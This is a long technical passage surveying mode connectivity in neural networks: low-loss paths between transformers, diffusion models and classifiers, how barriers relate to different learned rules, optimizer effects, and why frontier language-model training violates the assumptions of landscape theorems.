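The training loss along the path stayed below 0.04 for the one pair of DDPMs tested and reached at most 0.09 for the one pair of NanoCLIP models. With Draxler's method, the loss peaked at 0.17 for the same DDPMs and 6.69 for the same NanoCLIP models. The DDPMs in the middle of the path generally produced worse images of flowers than those at the ends, although their training loss was almost the same.

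### Straight lines between transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough to align transformers, because they have other symmetries too. Each transformer layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*. With suitable normalization, we can rotate this list and adjust the weights around it without changing the network's function. We can also reorder the attention heads, which move information between words. Within each head, some pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so we can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by the inverse without changing the output.

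Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained such transformations to lower the loss near the middle of the line. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.45 with permutations alone, and to zero when they also allowed rotations. For small language models similar to GPT-2, it fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with permutations alone, and to 0.41 with rotations as well. *Perplexity*, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss per token, and lower is better. A barrier of 0.41 multiplies it by about 1.5.

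Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, apply similar transformations to both networks instead of one. They prove that transforming both adds no new possibilities, since one transformation can absorb the other, so the lower barriers must come from an easier optimization problem. For two Pythia language models with 6.9 billion parameters, perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is 13.22 and 12.98 at the endpoints and 15.71 at the midpoint. The corresponding losses are 2.58, 2.56 and 2.75, so the barrier is 0.18.

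That figure understates how much the loss rises along the path. A tenth of the way along, the perplexity has fallen to 9.72, and from there to the midpoint the loss rises by 0.48. The initial drop probably occurs because Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText, which let the mixed networks adapt to it, while the original models at the ends of the path had learned from a broader collection called the Pile. Because of this difference in training data, the experiment does not measure a barrier in the models' own training loss.

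Scale alone does not remove the barrier. Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models still had a barrier of 1.53 after matching, with perplexity rising from about 11 at the endpoints to about 52 at the midpoint between them. Li and Shen suggest that differences in training data, initialization and optimization may matter. Even when the barrier on WikiText is small, the mixture can perform much worse on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 83.9% and the matched mixture scored 64.4%.

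The table gives barriers along straight lines before and after matching, and the highest training loss along curved paths. The parameter counts for Theus and colleagues' models are estimates based on layer sizes.

| Study | Networks | Data used to measure loss | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theus and colleagues | Image transformer, about 3 million parameters | CIFAR-10, test images | Straight | 1.69 → 0.00 |
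| Theus and colleagues | Language model, about 45 million parameters | BookCorpus, test text | Straight | 4.35 → 0.41 |
| Tian and colleagues | ResNet18, about 11 million parameters | CIFAR-10, training images | Curved | 0.04, or 0.006 after tuning |
| Li and Shen | Image transformer (ViT-L), about 300 million parameters | ImageNet | Straight | 6.47 → 0.66 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | WikiText, test text | Straight | 3.74 → 0.18 |
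| Li and Shen | OLMo, 7 billion parameters | WikiText, test text | Straight | 8.10 → 1.53 |
| Yao and colleagues | DDPM, size not stated | Flowers102, training images | Curved | Below 0.04 |
| Yao and colleagues | NanoCLIP, size not stated | Flickr30k, training images and captions | Curved | 0.09 |

### Limits of connectivity experiments

Tian and colleagues hypothesize, without a supporting theory, that all networks trained by SGD may lie in one connected low-loss region. Finding low-loss paths between all ten of ten random pairs is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Most of the pairs come from a single training recipe, although *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines models trained with AdamW and Muon. A sublevel set also contains networks that ordinary training rarely or never finds, and connected networks can behave differently.

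Each path also shows that its ends are connected only at loss levels at or above its peak. If a path peaks at 0.04, its ends are connected within the sublevel set at 0.04, but they could still lie in separate components at 0.03, just as the sublevel sets of the loss (ab − 1)² have two components at levels below 1.

Failure to find a path is also weak evidence that none exists. Draxler's method failed on NanoCLIP, but Yao and colleagues found a low-loss path between the same two networks. A barrier on the straight line between two networks rules out only that line, as the two-neuron example shows.

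Matching leaves a further gap between one network and its relabelled copy, because the line ends at the copy. This hardly matters for rotations, since we can rotate the residual stream gradually and adjust the weights to keep the loss constant all the way from the original to its rotated copy. We cannot reorder neurons gradually in this way. In Nguyen's example with two ReLU neurons and two outputs, the original network and its reordered copy lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set, so a line with zero barrier to the copy would not connect the other network to the original at zero loss. Spare neurons can connect the original to its reordered copy, as the three-neuron swap showed.

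None of these methods resembles ordinary training, because both ends of the path are given in advance. In Tian and colleagues' method, the steps towards the destination are not chosen to reduce the training loss, and the training between them only reverses the increase in loss they cause. The path therefore does not satisfy the reachability constraint, even if its loss stays close to zero. An experimenter could use this method to reach a network with a particular goal only if they already had a copy of that network.

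## Connected networks that behave differently

Two networks joined by a low-loss path may still solve their task in different ways. Experimenters have found bent low-loss paths between networks that fit the same data by different rules. The loss along the straight line between two networks is a better indicator of such differences. In several experiments, networks with a barrier on that line also generalized differently, but some networks generalize alike despite a barrier, and others generalize differently without one.

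### One loss surface for two situations

The loss (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)² from the previous section illustrates the difficulty. Both neurons received the same input, and network A, which used only the first neuron, computed the same function as network B, which used only the second.

If each neuron instead has its own input, the output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. When both inputs always equal 1 in training, the loss is the same function of the parameters as before, but A's output now depends only on x₁ and B's only on x₂. The straight line between them still has a barrier of ¼, and the path with one bend still has zero loss. On the first piece of that path, the output for the new input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0 while the training output stays at 1.

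Since the two loss surfaces are identical, we cannot determine from the loss alone whether A and B behave alike. We also need to know the network's symmetries. With a shared input, exchanging the neurons of B removes the barrier without changing B's function, but with separate inputs, the exchange turns B into a network that relies on the other input.

A straight path can also join networks that behave differently. For the loss (a + b − 1)² in the first section, a straight line of zero loss connects a network that uses only x₁ to one that uses only x₂.

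### Text classifiers that learned different rules

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 versions of the already trained language model BERT, each fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuning runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer.

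A classifier can do well on this task by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A diagnostic test called HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". A classifier that always takes the shortcut scores 0% on the pairs that share words but have the answer "no".

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at eleven points on the straight line between each pair of networks. From these they calculated the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. If the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the barrier for the whole line is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.1 because the loss rises between the two low points. They then grouped the networks by convexity gap, without using the diagnostic scores, and did the same for two other tasks. The table gives the average scores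 of the larger and smaller groups.

| Task | Ordinary test, larger and smaller group | Diagnostic test, larger and smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (F1 score) | 0.879, 0.872 | 0.436, 0.424 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (correlation) | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.537, 0.576 |

The result is clearest on the first task, where all 12 networks in the smaller group did much worse on HANS than the larger group's average. The larger group still got about 70% of these pairs wrong, so most of its networks had not learned the intended rule either. Juneja and colleagues found that these networks were sensitive to grammatical structure but tended to use a different shortcut, answering "yes" when the second sentence was a complete grammatical part of the first.

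The other tasks provide weaker evidence. On the question task, the groups differed more on the ordinary test than on the diagnostic one, relative to the spread within the larger group. On the grammaticality task, the smaller group contained only one of the 48 networks.

Sharpness predicted the HANS scores poorly. Grouping the networks by plain distance between their weights worked about as well as grouping them by the convexity gap, so the barriers may accompany the difference in rules without causing it.

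Juneja and colleagues also easily found bent paths between the two kinds of network along which loss on the original task stayed nearly constant, though performance on HANS got worse. They describe the groups as basins that trap training, because networks near the centre of a group settled further into it as fine-tuning continued, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger group. The bent paths show that high loss does not completely surround either group, but training did not follow these paths out.

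The pattern also depended on pretraining. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. It did better on HANS, and its fine-tuned versions formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were similar in size.

### Image classifiers with a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled what their networks learned by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct class. A network could classify an image by the position of the box or by the object pictured. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, moving the box at random worsens the performance of a network that relies on it but doesn't affect one that ignores it.

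A curved path of low loss joined a ResNet-18 trained on images with boxes to one trained on images without them. The straight line between the two networks had a loss barrier, even after their neurons were reordered. The curved path depended on the data used to find it, and performance changed along it when the boxes were moved or the objects were replaced.

Lubana and colleagues argue that a path between different mechanisms must exist in any sufficiently overparameterized network. They cite the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues. That theorem requires only one extra neuron per layer, but it connects copies of a single solution, which all behave alike. Nguyen's theorem covers networks with different mechanisms, but it requires a layer with more neurons than there are training examples.

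They also conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. They prove a result in the opposite direction for a small ReLU network, showing that two networks that rely on features of different complexity cannot have a straight zero-loss path between them.

All output weights in this network are equal and positive, so if a neuron switches on or off along the line, its contribution bends upwards and no other neuron can bend downwards to compensate. The loss can therefore stay at zero only if no neuron switches on or off for any training example, but features of different complexity require different switching patterns. This does not prove that a barrier implies a different mechanism.

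### Fine-tuning on data without the cue

A natural way to reduce a network's reliance on the box is to continue training it on images without boxes. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, 60% of them with boxes, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean ones. In the last column of the table, the box indicates one class and the object is random, so high accuracy means the network relies on the box. Guessing would score 10%.

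| Training method | No box | Box in a random position | Correct box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

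After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified clean images fairly well but still followed the box whenever one was present. This is expected. Clean images contain no boxes, so the loss on them does not depend on how the network responds to a box, and minimizing that loss need not remove the response.

Fine-tuning changed the mechanism more when the network had less besides the boxes to rely on. When 90% of the original images had boxes, accuracy with randomly placed boxes was 49.6% after fine-tuning at the medium rate. In a related experiment where every original image had a box, even a small learning rate produced a network that responded differently from the original, and there was a barrier on the straight line between the two. A large learning rate had the same effect at lower proportions of boxes, but with only 2,500 clean images, accuracy on clean images was also rather poor.

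Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the new network and the original, and the other rewards similar internal responses to images with and without boxes. Either term alone raised accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes to about 69%, so creating a barrier is not the only way to change the mechanism.

### Later tests of straight paths

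Work from 2025 and 2026 supports using straight low-loss paths as a clue, but it has made the absence of such a path harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues note that these paths usually exist only if the two networks shared the early part of training or have been suitably matched. The classifiers of Juneja and colleagues shared their pretraining, and an attempt to match their neurons produced no better order than the original, so a failure of matching is unlikely to explain the barriers between them.

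This concern is more serious for networks trained from scratch. Lubana and colleagues considered only reordering and thought that other symmetries were unlikely to matter. As the previous section described, Theus and colleagues have since found that allowing for the other symmetries of transformers can reduce the barrier more than reordering alone, or even remove it. Someone who tries only reordering could therefore mistake a leftover barrier for a sign of different mechanisms.

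*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) reports a pattern like the one Juneja and colleagues found, this time in language models with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained for one task. The researchers compared an adapter trained in English with one trained in another language. On two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions, the English adapter already worked in the other language, and the straight line between the two adapters had no barrier. On mathematics problems, the adapters were not connected by such a line.

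Training may not move along a path even if the loss stays low there. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) studies pairs of image classifiers that shared their first k epochs (passes through the data) and then trained separately. The loss barrier between them shrank as k grew, but barriers in curvature persisted at larger k, so a low-loss line between two networks could still be sharper in the middle than at its ends. Noise in SGD tends to push networks toward flatter regions, so it can keep each network near its own end.

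### AdamW and Muon

The choice of optimizer also affects which low-loss networks training finds. AdamW is a version of Adam with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole, with steps about equally large in all of the matrix's main directions.

If training with weight decay λ converges, known results limit where it can end. Under AdamW, no weight can be larger than 1/λ in absolute value. Under Muon, the limit applies to each matrix's largest *singular value*, the most by which the matrix can stretch an input. Zhang, Kim and colleagues, in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), use these limits to define an optimizer's *regularized solution set*:

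O(λ) = {θ : the loss at θ is the lowest possible, and R(θ) ≤ 1/λ}.

Here R is the largest absolute weight for AdamW and the largest singular value for Muon. The set contains every lowest-loss point the optimizer could converge to, and possibly others it never reaches.

For networks with one hidden ReLU layer that can fit the data exactly, Zhang and colleagues prove that each optimizer's set is connected when the network is wide enough. For Muon, 4P neurons are enough, where P is the number of on–off patterns a neuron can have across the training examples. The proof merges neurons that have the same pattern and the same sign of output weight, which leaves at most 2P in use. A layer of 4P neurons then has room for two such networks side by side.

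This width can be very large. Ten examples with two inputs allow about 20 patterns, so 80 neurons are enough, but 1,000 examples with three inputs allow about a million patterns, which raises the sufficient width to about four million neurons. Nguyen's theorem, which puts no limit on the weights, requires only 1,001 neurons for the same data. For AdamW, the sufficient width also depends on the weight decay.

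At large width, whether the two optimizers' sets overlap depends on the weight decay. Even if they don't, both sets lie in one connected zero-loss set.

### Two neurons, two optimizers

At width 2, the sets can lie in separate components of the zero-loss set. In the construction by Zhang and colleagues, every training input x is paired with −x, every target is 1, and the neurons have no biases. A neuron cannot be active on both x and −x, so one neuron must be active on x and the other on −x. Each way of dividing the pairs between the two neurons gives a separate component.

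Any path from one component to another must pass through a point where a neuron's weighted sum is zero on some pair. That neuron then returns zero for both inputs in the pair, and the other neuron can be active on only one of them. The network therefore returns 0 for an input whose correct answer is 1, so the loss, half the total squared error, is at least ½ there.

The smallest version has two inputs. One choice of training inputs is (0.8, 0.2), (−0.8, 1.8) and their mirror images. If we ignore the order of the neurons, there are two components, and all the networks within each component compute the same function. The last two columns of the table give the smallest limit 1/λ that allows each function.

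| Function | Output for the new input (0, 1) | Smallest limit, AdamW | Smallest limit, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 1.25 times the absolute value of x₁ | 0 | 1.12 | 1.58 |

If AdamW's limit is between 1.00 and 1.12, its set contains only the first function. If Muon's limit is between 1.58 and 1.68, its set contains only the second. If both hold, the optimizer determines whether the network uses x₂.

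These ranges are narrow. With a weight decay of 0.1, the limit is 10, and both optimizers' sets contain both functions. The theorem also does not show that training from a random start reaches zero loss.

Adding two neurons removes the barrier, because a layer of four can hold both networks side by side and we can gradually shift the output weights from one pair of neurons to the other. Every network on this path fits the data exactly, but the two at the ends still behave differently on other inputs. The network halfway along the path returns ½ for the input (0, 1).

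### Language models trained with different optimizers

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets. Both models in each pair were trained with the same optimizer. They aligned each pair with the method of Theus and colleagues, then measured the barrier in validation loss along the straight line between the two models and along a path with one trained bend.

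| Text | AdamW, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, straight | Muon, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

They then joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. They report that these models have about 50 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list imply about 150 million. Along the path they tracked the *stable rank* of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has stable rank 4, while one with 10, 1, 1 and 1 has stable rank 1.03.

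The stable rank rose from 60.6 at the AdamW end of the path to 139.9 at the Muon end, while the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. Any continuous path between these models has to pass through the ranks in between, so the notable result is that the loss stayed nearly level. The limits in the theory probably do not explain the difference in rank, because with the weight decays used here they would allow weights as large as 10 under AdamW and singular values as large as 100 under Muon.

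Stable rank describes the weights, so two models with different stable ranks could still make similar predictions on most text. On text from a different collection, models partway along such paths had lower loss than interpolating between the losses at the two ends would predict. This may mean that the two optimizers led the models to learn different things, but mixing two models can also improve predictions when both have learned nearly the same rules.

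### Paths as evidence about learned goals

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot establish that a widely deployed general AI system is safe, because networks that perform equally well in training can compute their answers differently and so generalize differently. Measuring loss along straight-line paths between networks could supplement such tests. Juneja and colleagues found that convexity gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS scores, so they could group the networks without any examples on which the rules disagree.

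Interpreting the groups does require such examples, or a reference network whose rule is already known. Suppose we had one CoinRun agent known to seek the coin and another whose goal was unknown. If there were a barrier on the straight line between them after careful matching, we would have reason to test the second agent on levels where the coin has moved. A straight path without a barrier would be weak evidence that the second agent also seeks the coin, since straight paths can join different mechanisms. A bent path would be almost no evidence about its goal, because bent paths join networks whether or not they share a mechanism.

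## Frontier language-model training against the assumptions of the theorems

Pretraining a large language model violates nearly every assumption of Nguyen's theorems and misses the width condition by a factor of tens of millions. Small fine-tuning runs come closer. Language models may still have no bad valleys, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary to rule them out.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pretraining* adjusts its parameters to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code. Developers then train it on demonstrations (*supervised fine-tuning*) and on tasks with rewards (*reinforcement learning*). The makers of the strongest closed models do not publish their widths or token counts, so the calculations below use models with public weights.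 The main example is the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

### Width and parameters against tokens

In the width theorems, N is the number of rows in the feature matrix. A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text and uses the same weights each time, so every token adds a row. N is therefore roughly the number of training tokens, not the number of documents.

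The neurons sit in feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, most feed-forward layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each such layer in the K2-Horizon model has 192 routed experts and one that is always active, with 1,792 neurons each, for a total of 193 × 1,792 = 345,856 neurons. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens, so the layer is too narrow by a factor of about 44 million.

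The table repeats the calculation for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

| Model | Neurons in a feed-forward layer | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per neuron | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 15.6 trillion | 293 million | 405 billion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,182,720 | 33 trillion | 28 million | 1.6 trillion | 21 |
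| K2-Horizon 375B | 345,856 | 15.1 trillion | 44 million | 379 billion | 40 |

These figures overstate how close the newer models come to the required width. Each token passes through only nine of K2-Horizon's 193 experts. Nguyen's theorem also requires that width in the first hidden layer. K2-Horizon's first three feed-forward layers have no experts and only 16,384 neurons each, which is too few by a factor of about 920 million. A layer with the required 15.1 trillion neurons, each with 6,144 incoming and 6,144 outgoing weights, would need nearly half a million times as many parameters as the whole model.

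*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per layer. The model card lists 3,072 neurons per expert, or about 2.75 million per layer. At one neuron per token, that width would cover the text of about twenty novels.

The models come much closer to meeting the assumption when size is measured by parameter count, but each still has far more training tokens than parameters, so Cooper's formula for the dimension of the zero-loss set, D − N, gives a negative number. Smaller models are further off, with K2-Horizon's 3.7B model trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

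The shortfall also depends on the theorem. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli's result on low-loss paths between particular trained networks requires a width of roughly √N, which is 3.9 million neurons for 15.1 trillion tokens. K2-Horizon is too narrow by a factor of 11. Even a wider model would not meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem does not cover transformers.

### The other assumptions

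The table shows whether frontier language-model training meets the conditions of Nguyen's theorem on connected sublevel sets, and other conditions that a reader might take for granted when applying the theorem.

| Assumption | K2-Horizon 375B in pretraining | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer wider than the number of examples | 16,384 neurons, 15.1 trillion tokens | No |
| More parameters than examples | 379 billion parameters, 15.1 trillion tokens | No |
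| One fixed, finite data set | Data mixture changed after 7.05 trillion tokens | No |
| Zero loss attainable or approachable | Some identical contexts have different continuations | No |
| All inputs distinct | True of long contexts, not of very short ones | Mostly |
| Fully connected layers that narrow towards the output | Attention, experts, constant width between layers | No |
| Strictly monotonic activation function | Each neuron multiplies two functions of its input | No |
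| Loss convex in the outputs | Cross-entropy | Yes |
| No weight penalty | Weight decay of 0.073 | No |
| Unlimited weights and time | Finite precision, 450,000 steps | No |

The narrowing condition fails at the output. K2-Horizon has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so every hidden layer from the second onwards would have to be wider than 250,624. Its layers output vectors of only 6,144 numbers.

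A small change in the weights can make the router pick another expert, which can make the network's output jump. Such jumps make the loss discontinuous in the parameters, whereas the proofs rely on the outputs changing continuously with the weights.

The loss surface also changes during training. DeepSeek started with full attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones, and later switched to a sparse version. After the switch, the same parameters computed a different function, so a path that descended the old loss surface is not guaranteed to descend the new one.

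Weight decay undermines the proofs' most-used step, in which an idle neuron keeps whatever weights the prover gives it. K2-Horizon used a learning rate of 0.00014 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.073, so each step shrank every weight by about one part in 98,000. Over 450,000 steps, a weight with no gradient would fall to about 1% of its starting value. The theorem of Kim and colleagues allows a weight penalty, but only for a single hidden ReLU layer and with the penalty inside the loss. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also departs from a penalty on all weights, applying decay to most weight matrices but not to the tables that translate between tokens and internal numbers.

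### Why pretraining ends above zero loss

Suppose half the sentences beginning "The coin landed" continue with "heads" and half with "tails". A model minimizes its average loss on new text by giving each word a probability of 0.5, which yields a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If it gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.20. The *irreducible loss* is the average unpredictability of this kind across all text.

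A model that had memorized its training data could push its loss on that data below the irreducible level by recalling the next token in each passage. In a single pass, however, the model predicts each token before training on it, so the training loss tracks the loss on new text and can't fall below that level.

Current pretraining makes close to a single pass over the data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion, and four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 21.9 trillion from a corpus of about 22 trillion, though parts of either corpus may repeat. K2-Horizon's engineers set an automatic alert for when the loss stayed above 0.95 for five steps and exceeded 0.99 at least once. This alert would be useful only if the loss were normally below 0.95, and probably not far below. A loss of 0.95 corresponds to a typical probability of 39% for the correct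 token.

More passes over the same text would lower the training loss, but probably not to zero. K2-Horizon's weights occupy 758 gigabytes, or about 0.4 bits per pretraining token. The weights, together with corrections to the model's predictions, are enough to reconstruct the corpus, so on average they can't take fewer bits than the information in the corpus. Memorization can therefore push the average loss at most 0.28 nats per token (0.4 bits times ln 2) below the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is higher than that, no setting of the stored weights fits the text perfectly.

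Even with unlimited precision, the training loss could not reach zero. K2-Horizon was trained on about 1.84 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens. When the model predicts the second token of a sequence, it has seen only the first, and there are just 250,624 possible first tokens. Each one therefore begins about 7,400 sequences on average, usually with different second tokens, and no network can give all of them probability 1. This affects only one prediction in 8,192, so it raises the lowest possible loss very little.

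Because pretraining ends above zero loss, the gradients on single examples do not vanish. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) gives the gradient at the model's outputs as the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. In the coin example, a perfect model still gets a push of ½ towards "heads" after one sentence and towards "tails" after another, and these pushes cancel only on average. The pushes resemble label noise, but the drift theorems assume a zero-loss set and need about 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. At K2-Horizon's learning rate, that is about 51 million steps, more than a hundred times the length of its pretraining.

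Networks with nearly the same loss above zero can also behave differently. Suppose two networks differ only on one token in a billion, where the second network's loss is higher by 10. Their average losses then differ by 0.00000001. K2-Horizon's pretraining would include about 15,000 such tokens, roughly one every 30 steps, so it would provide some evidence against the second network but very little per step. If the networks differ only on inputs absent from the data, training provides no evidence against the second network.

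### Repeated text and memorization

A network can memorize some passages while its average loss stays high. If a licence text appears thousands of times in the corpus, its loss can fall almost to zero. A layer of 345,856 neurons meets the theorem's width requirement for a subset of 345,855 tokens, about the length of two or three novels. But a path that keeps the loss on that subset at zero may raise it on the rest of the corpus, so the result for the subset does not extend to the whole corpus.

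Developers could make the parameter count sufficient by repeating data. If K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion training tokens had been 40 passes over 377 billion distinct ones, the model would have had slightly more parameters than distinct tokens, but its widest layers would still have been too narrow by a factor of about a million.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models, which have no separate experts. Extra experts add parameters without adding data. In the paper's largest comparison, both models have 20 billion training tokens, but the dense model has 1 billion parameters and the mixture has 8.5 billion. The mixture therefore has 2.4 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which brings it closer to the overparameterized case even before any repetition.

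Rewritten text is harder to classify as new or duplicate. The K2-Horizon project's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of which are rewrites of existing material. DeepSeek's engineers filter out low-quality machine translations and the output of weaker models, which they call "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates existing information. Under the width theorems, a paraphrase counts as a new example because its wording differs, but a model that has learned the underlying fact may learn almost nothing more from it.

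### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually uses far less data than pretraining, but the amount varies widely. K2-Horizon's largest model was fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens, slightly less than one per parameter. The 7B model was fine-tuned on 250 billion tokens, about 28 per parameter.

Whether the large model is overparameterized depends on what it means to fit a token. The table's figures are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that all 330 billion tokens are distinct and count towards the loss.

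| Requirement for each token | Equations in total | Equations per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The correct token has one exact, specified probability | 330 billion | 0.87 |
| All 250,624 tokens have exact, specified probabilities | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 218,000 |
| The correct token is the most likely one | None, only inequalities | 0 |

If the equations are independent and have a solution, the solution set for the first requirement would typically have 379 − 330 = 49 billion dimensions. The second requirement, which applies when a model has to copy another model's probabilities exactly, leaves no free dimensions by this count. The third is the closest to ordinary training accuracy. An inequality such as "this score is higher than that one" doesn't remove a dimension, because small enough changes to the weights preserve it. If any network satisfies all the inequalities strictly, the set of such networks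 has the full 379 billion dimensions.

Small fine-tuning sets can meet the width condition too. A thousand demonstrations of 300 tokens each contain 300,000 tokens, fewer than the 345,856 neurons in one of K2-Horizon's wide layers. With enough passes over the data, the model may also bring the loss close to zero. But it still fails the theorems' conditions on architecture, and no theorem with the same width condition yet covers models like it.

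Such a small set constrains the model very little on inputs beyond the demonstrations, where its behavior depends largely on pretraining. Similarly, the image classifiers of Lubana and colleagues kept responding to the planted box after fine-tuning on images without one.

### Reinforcement learning

The landscape theorems assume fixed inputs and correct answers, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data. K2-Horizon's largest model acted in environments such as search engines and simulated users, a verifier scored the results, and training made successful behaviour more likely. As training changes the parameters, it also changes the situations the model encounters.

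The objective is also not convex in the model's outputs. Suppose a model chooses between two actions according to a single score z, and the rewarded action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The model's expected shortfall in reward is 0.98 at z = −4 and 0.50 at z = 0. If the objective were convex, the shortfall at the midpoint, z = −2, would be at most 0.74, but it is 0.88. The last step in the width-N proofs, which moves the outputs in a straight line, can therefore make the objective worse.

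A two-stage task shows how the changing data can matter even without a bad valley. An agent can stop and receive a reward of ½, or continue and attempt a harder step that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It continues with probability p and succeeds with probability q, and each probability depends on its own score. The expected reward is

(1 − p)/2 + pq.

From any starting point, raising q towards 1 and then raising p gives a path towards the maximum along which the reward never falls. Gradient ascent changes p and q at the same time, and while q is below ½ it lowers p, because stopping gives more reward. As p falls, the agent attempts the harder step less often, so q grows more slowly. The table shows how far p falls before q reaches ½, if p starts at ½ and the gradient steps are infinitely small.

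| Starting value of q | Lowest value of p | Attempts at the harder step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1 in 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 4 × 10²⁰ |

Exact gradient ascent would eventually recover in every case. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled attempts, and in the last case those attempts would never give a usable estimate.

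K2-Horizon's developers encountered a related problem when they applied their reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to a late checkpoint of the 0.9B model. The training caused *entropy collapse*, in which a model's outputs become nearly deterministic and it stops exploring alternatives. They responded by alternating between mathematics and coding tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the zero-loss set is the set of models that earn the maximum reward on every attempt. The gradient of the expected reward is zero at each of these models. They all score equally, as the coin-seeking and end-seeking agents did in CoinRun, and the theorems do not establish whether they form a connected set.

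### What is proved for attention

The nearest results for transformers concern much simpler models. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. The layer contains several *heads*, each with its own rule for computing the weights. Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, let the number of heads and the number of input tokens go to infinity, so that training moves a distribution of heads, as in the mean-field theory of wide networks.

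Training a single attention layer provably converges exponentially fast to the global optimum of an objective that combines the loss, a weight penalty and a term that rewards spreading the heads out. As in wide mean-field networks, the layer averages over its heads, so a loss that is convex in the layer's output is also convex in the distribution of heads. The proof requires random noise in the training and a *log-Sobolev inequality*, which ensures that the noise spreads the heads quickly enough. A sufficiently strong weight penalty guarantees this inequality.

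The theorem also implies that training ends at the same distribution of heads from every permitted starting distribution, because the combined objective has only one minimum. That minimum depends on the noise and the penalty as well as the loss.

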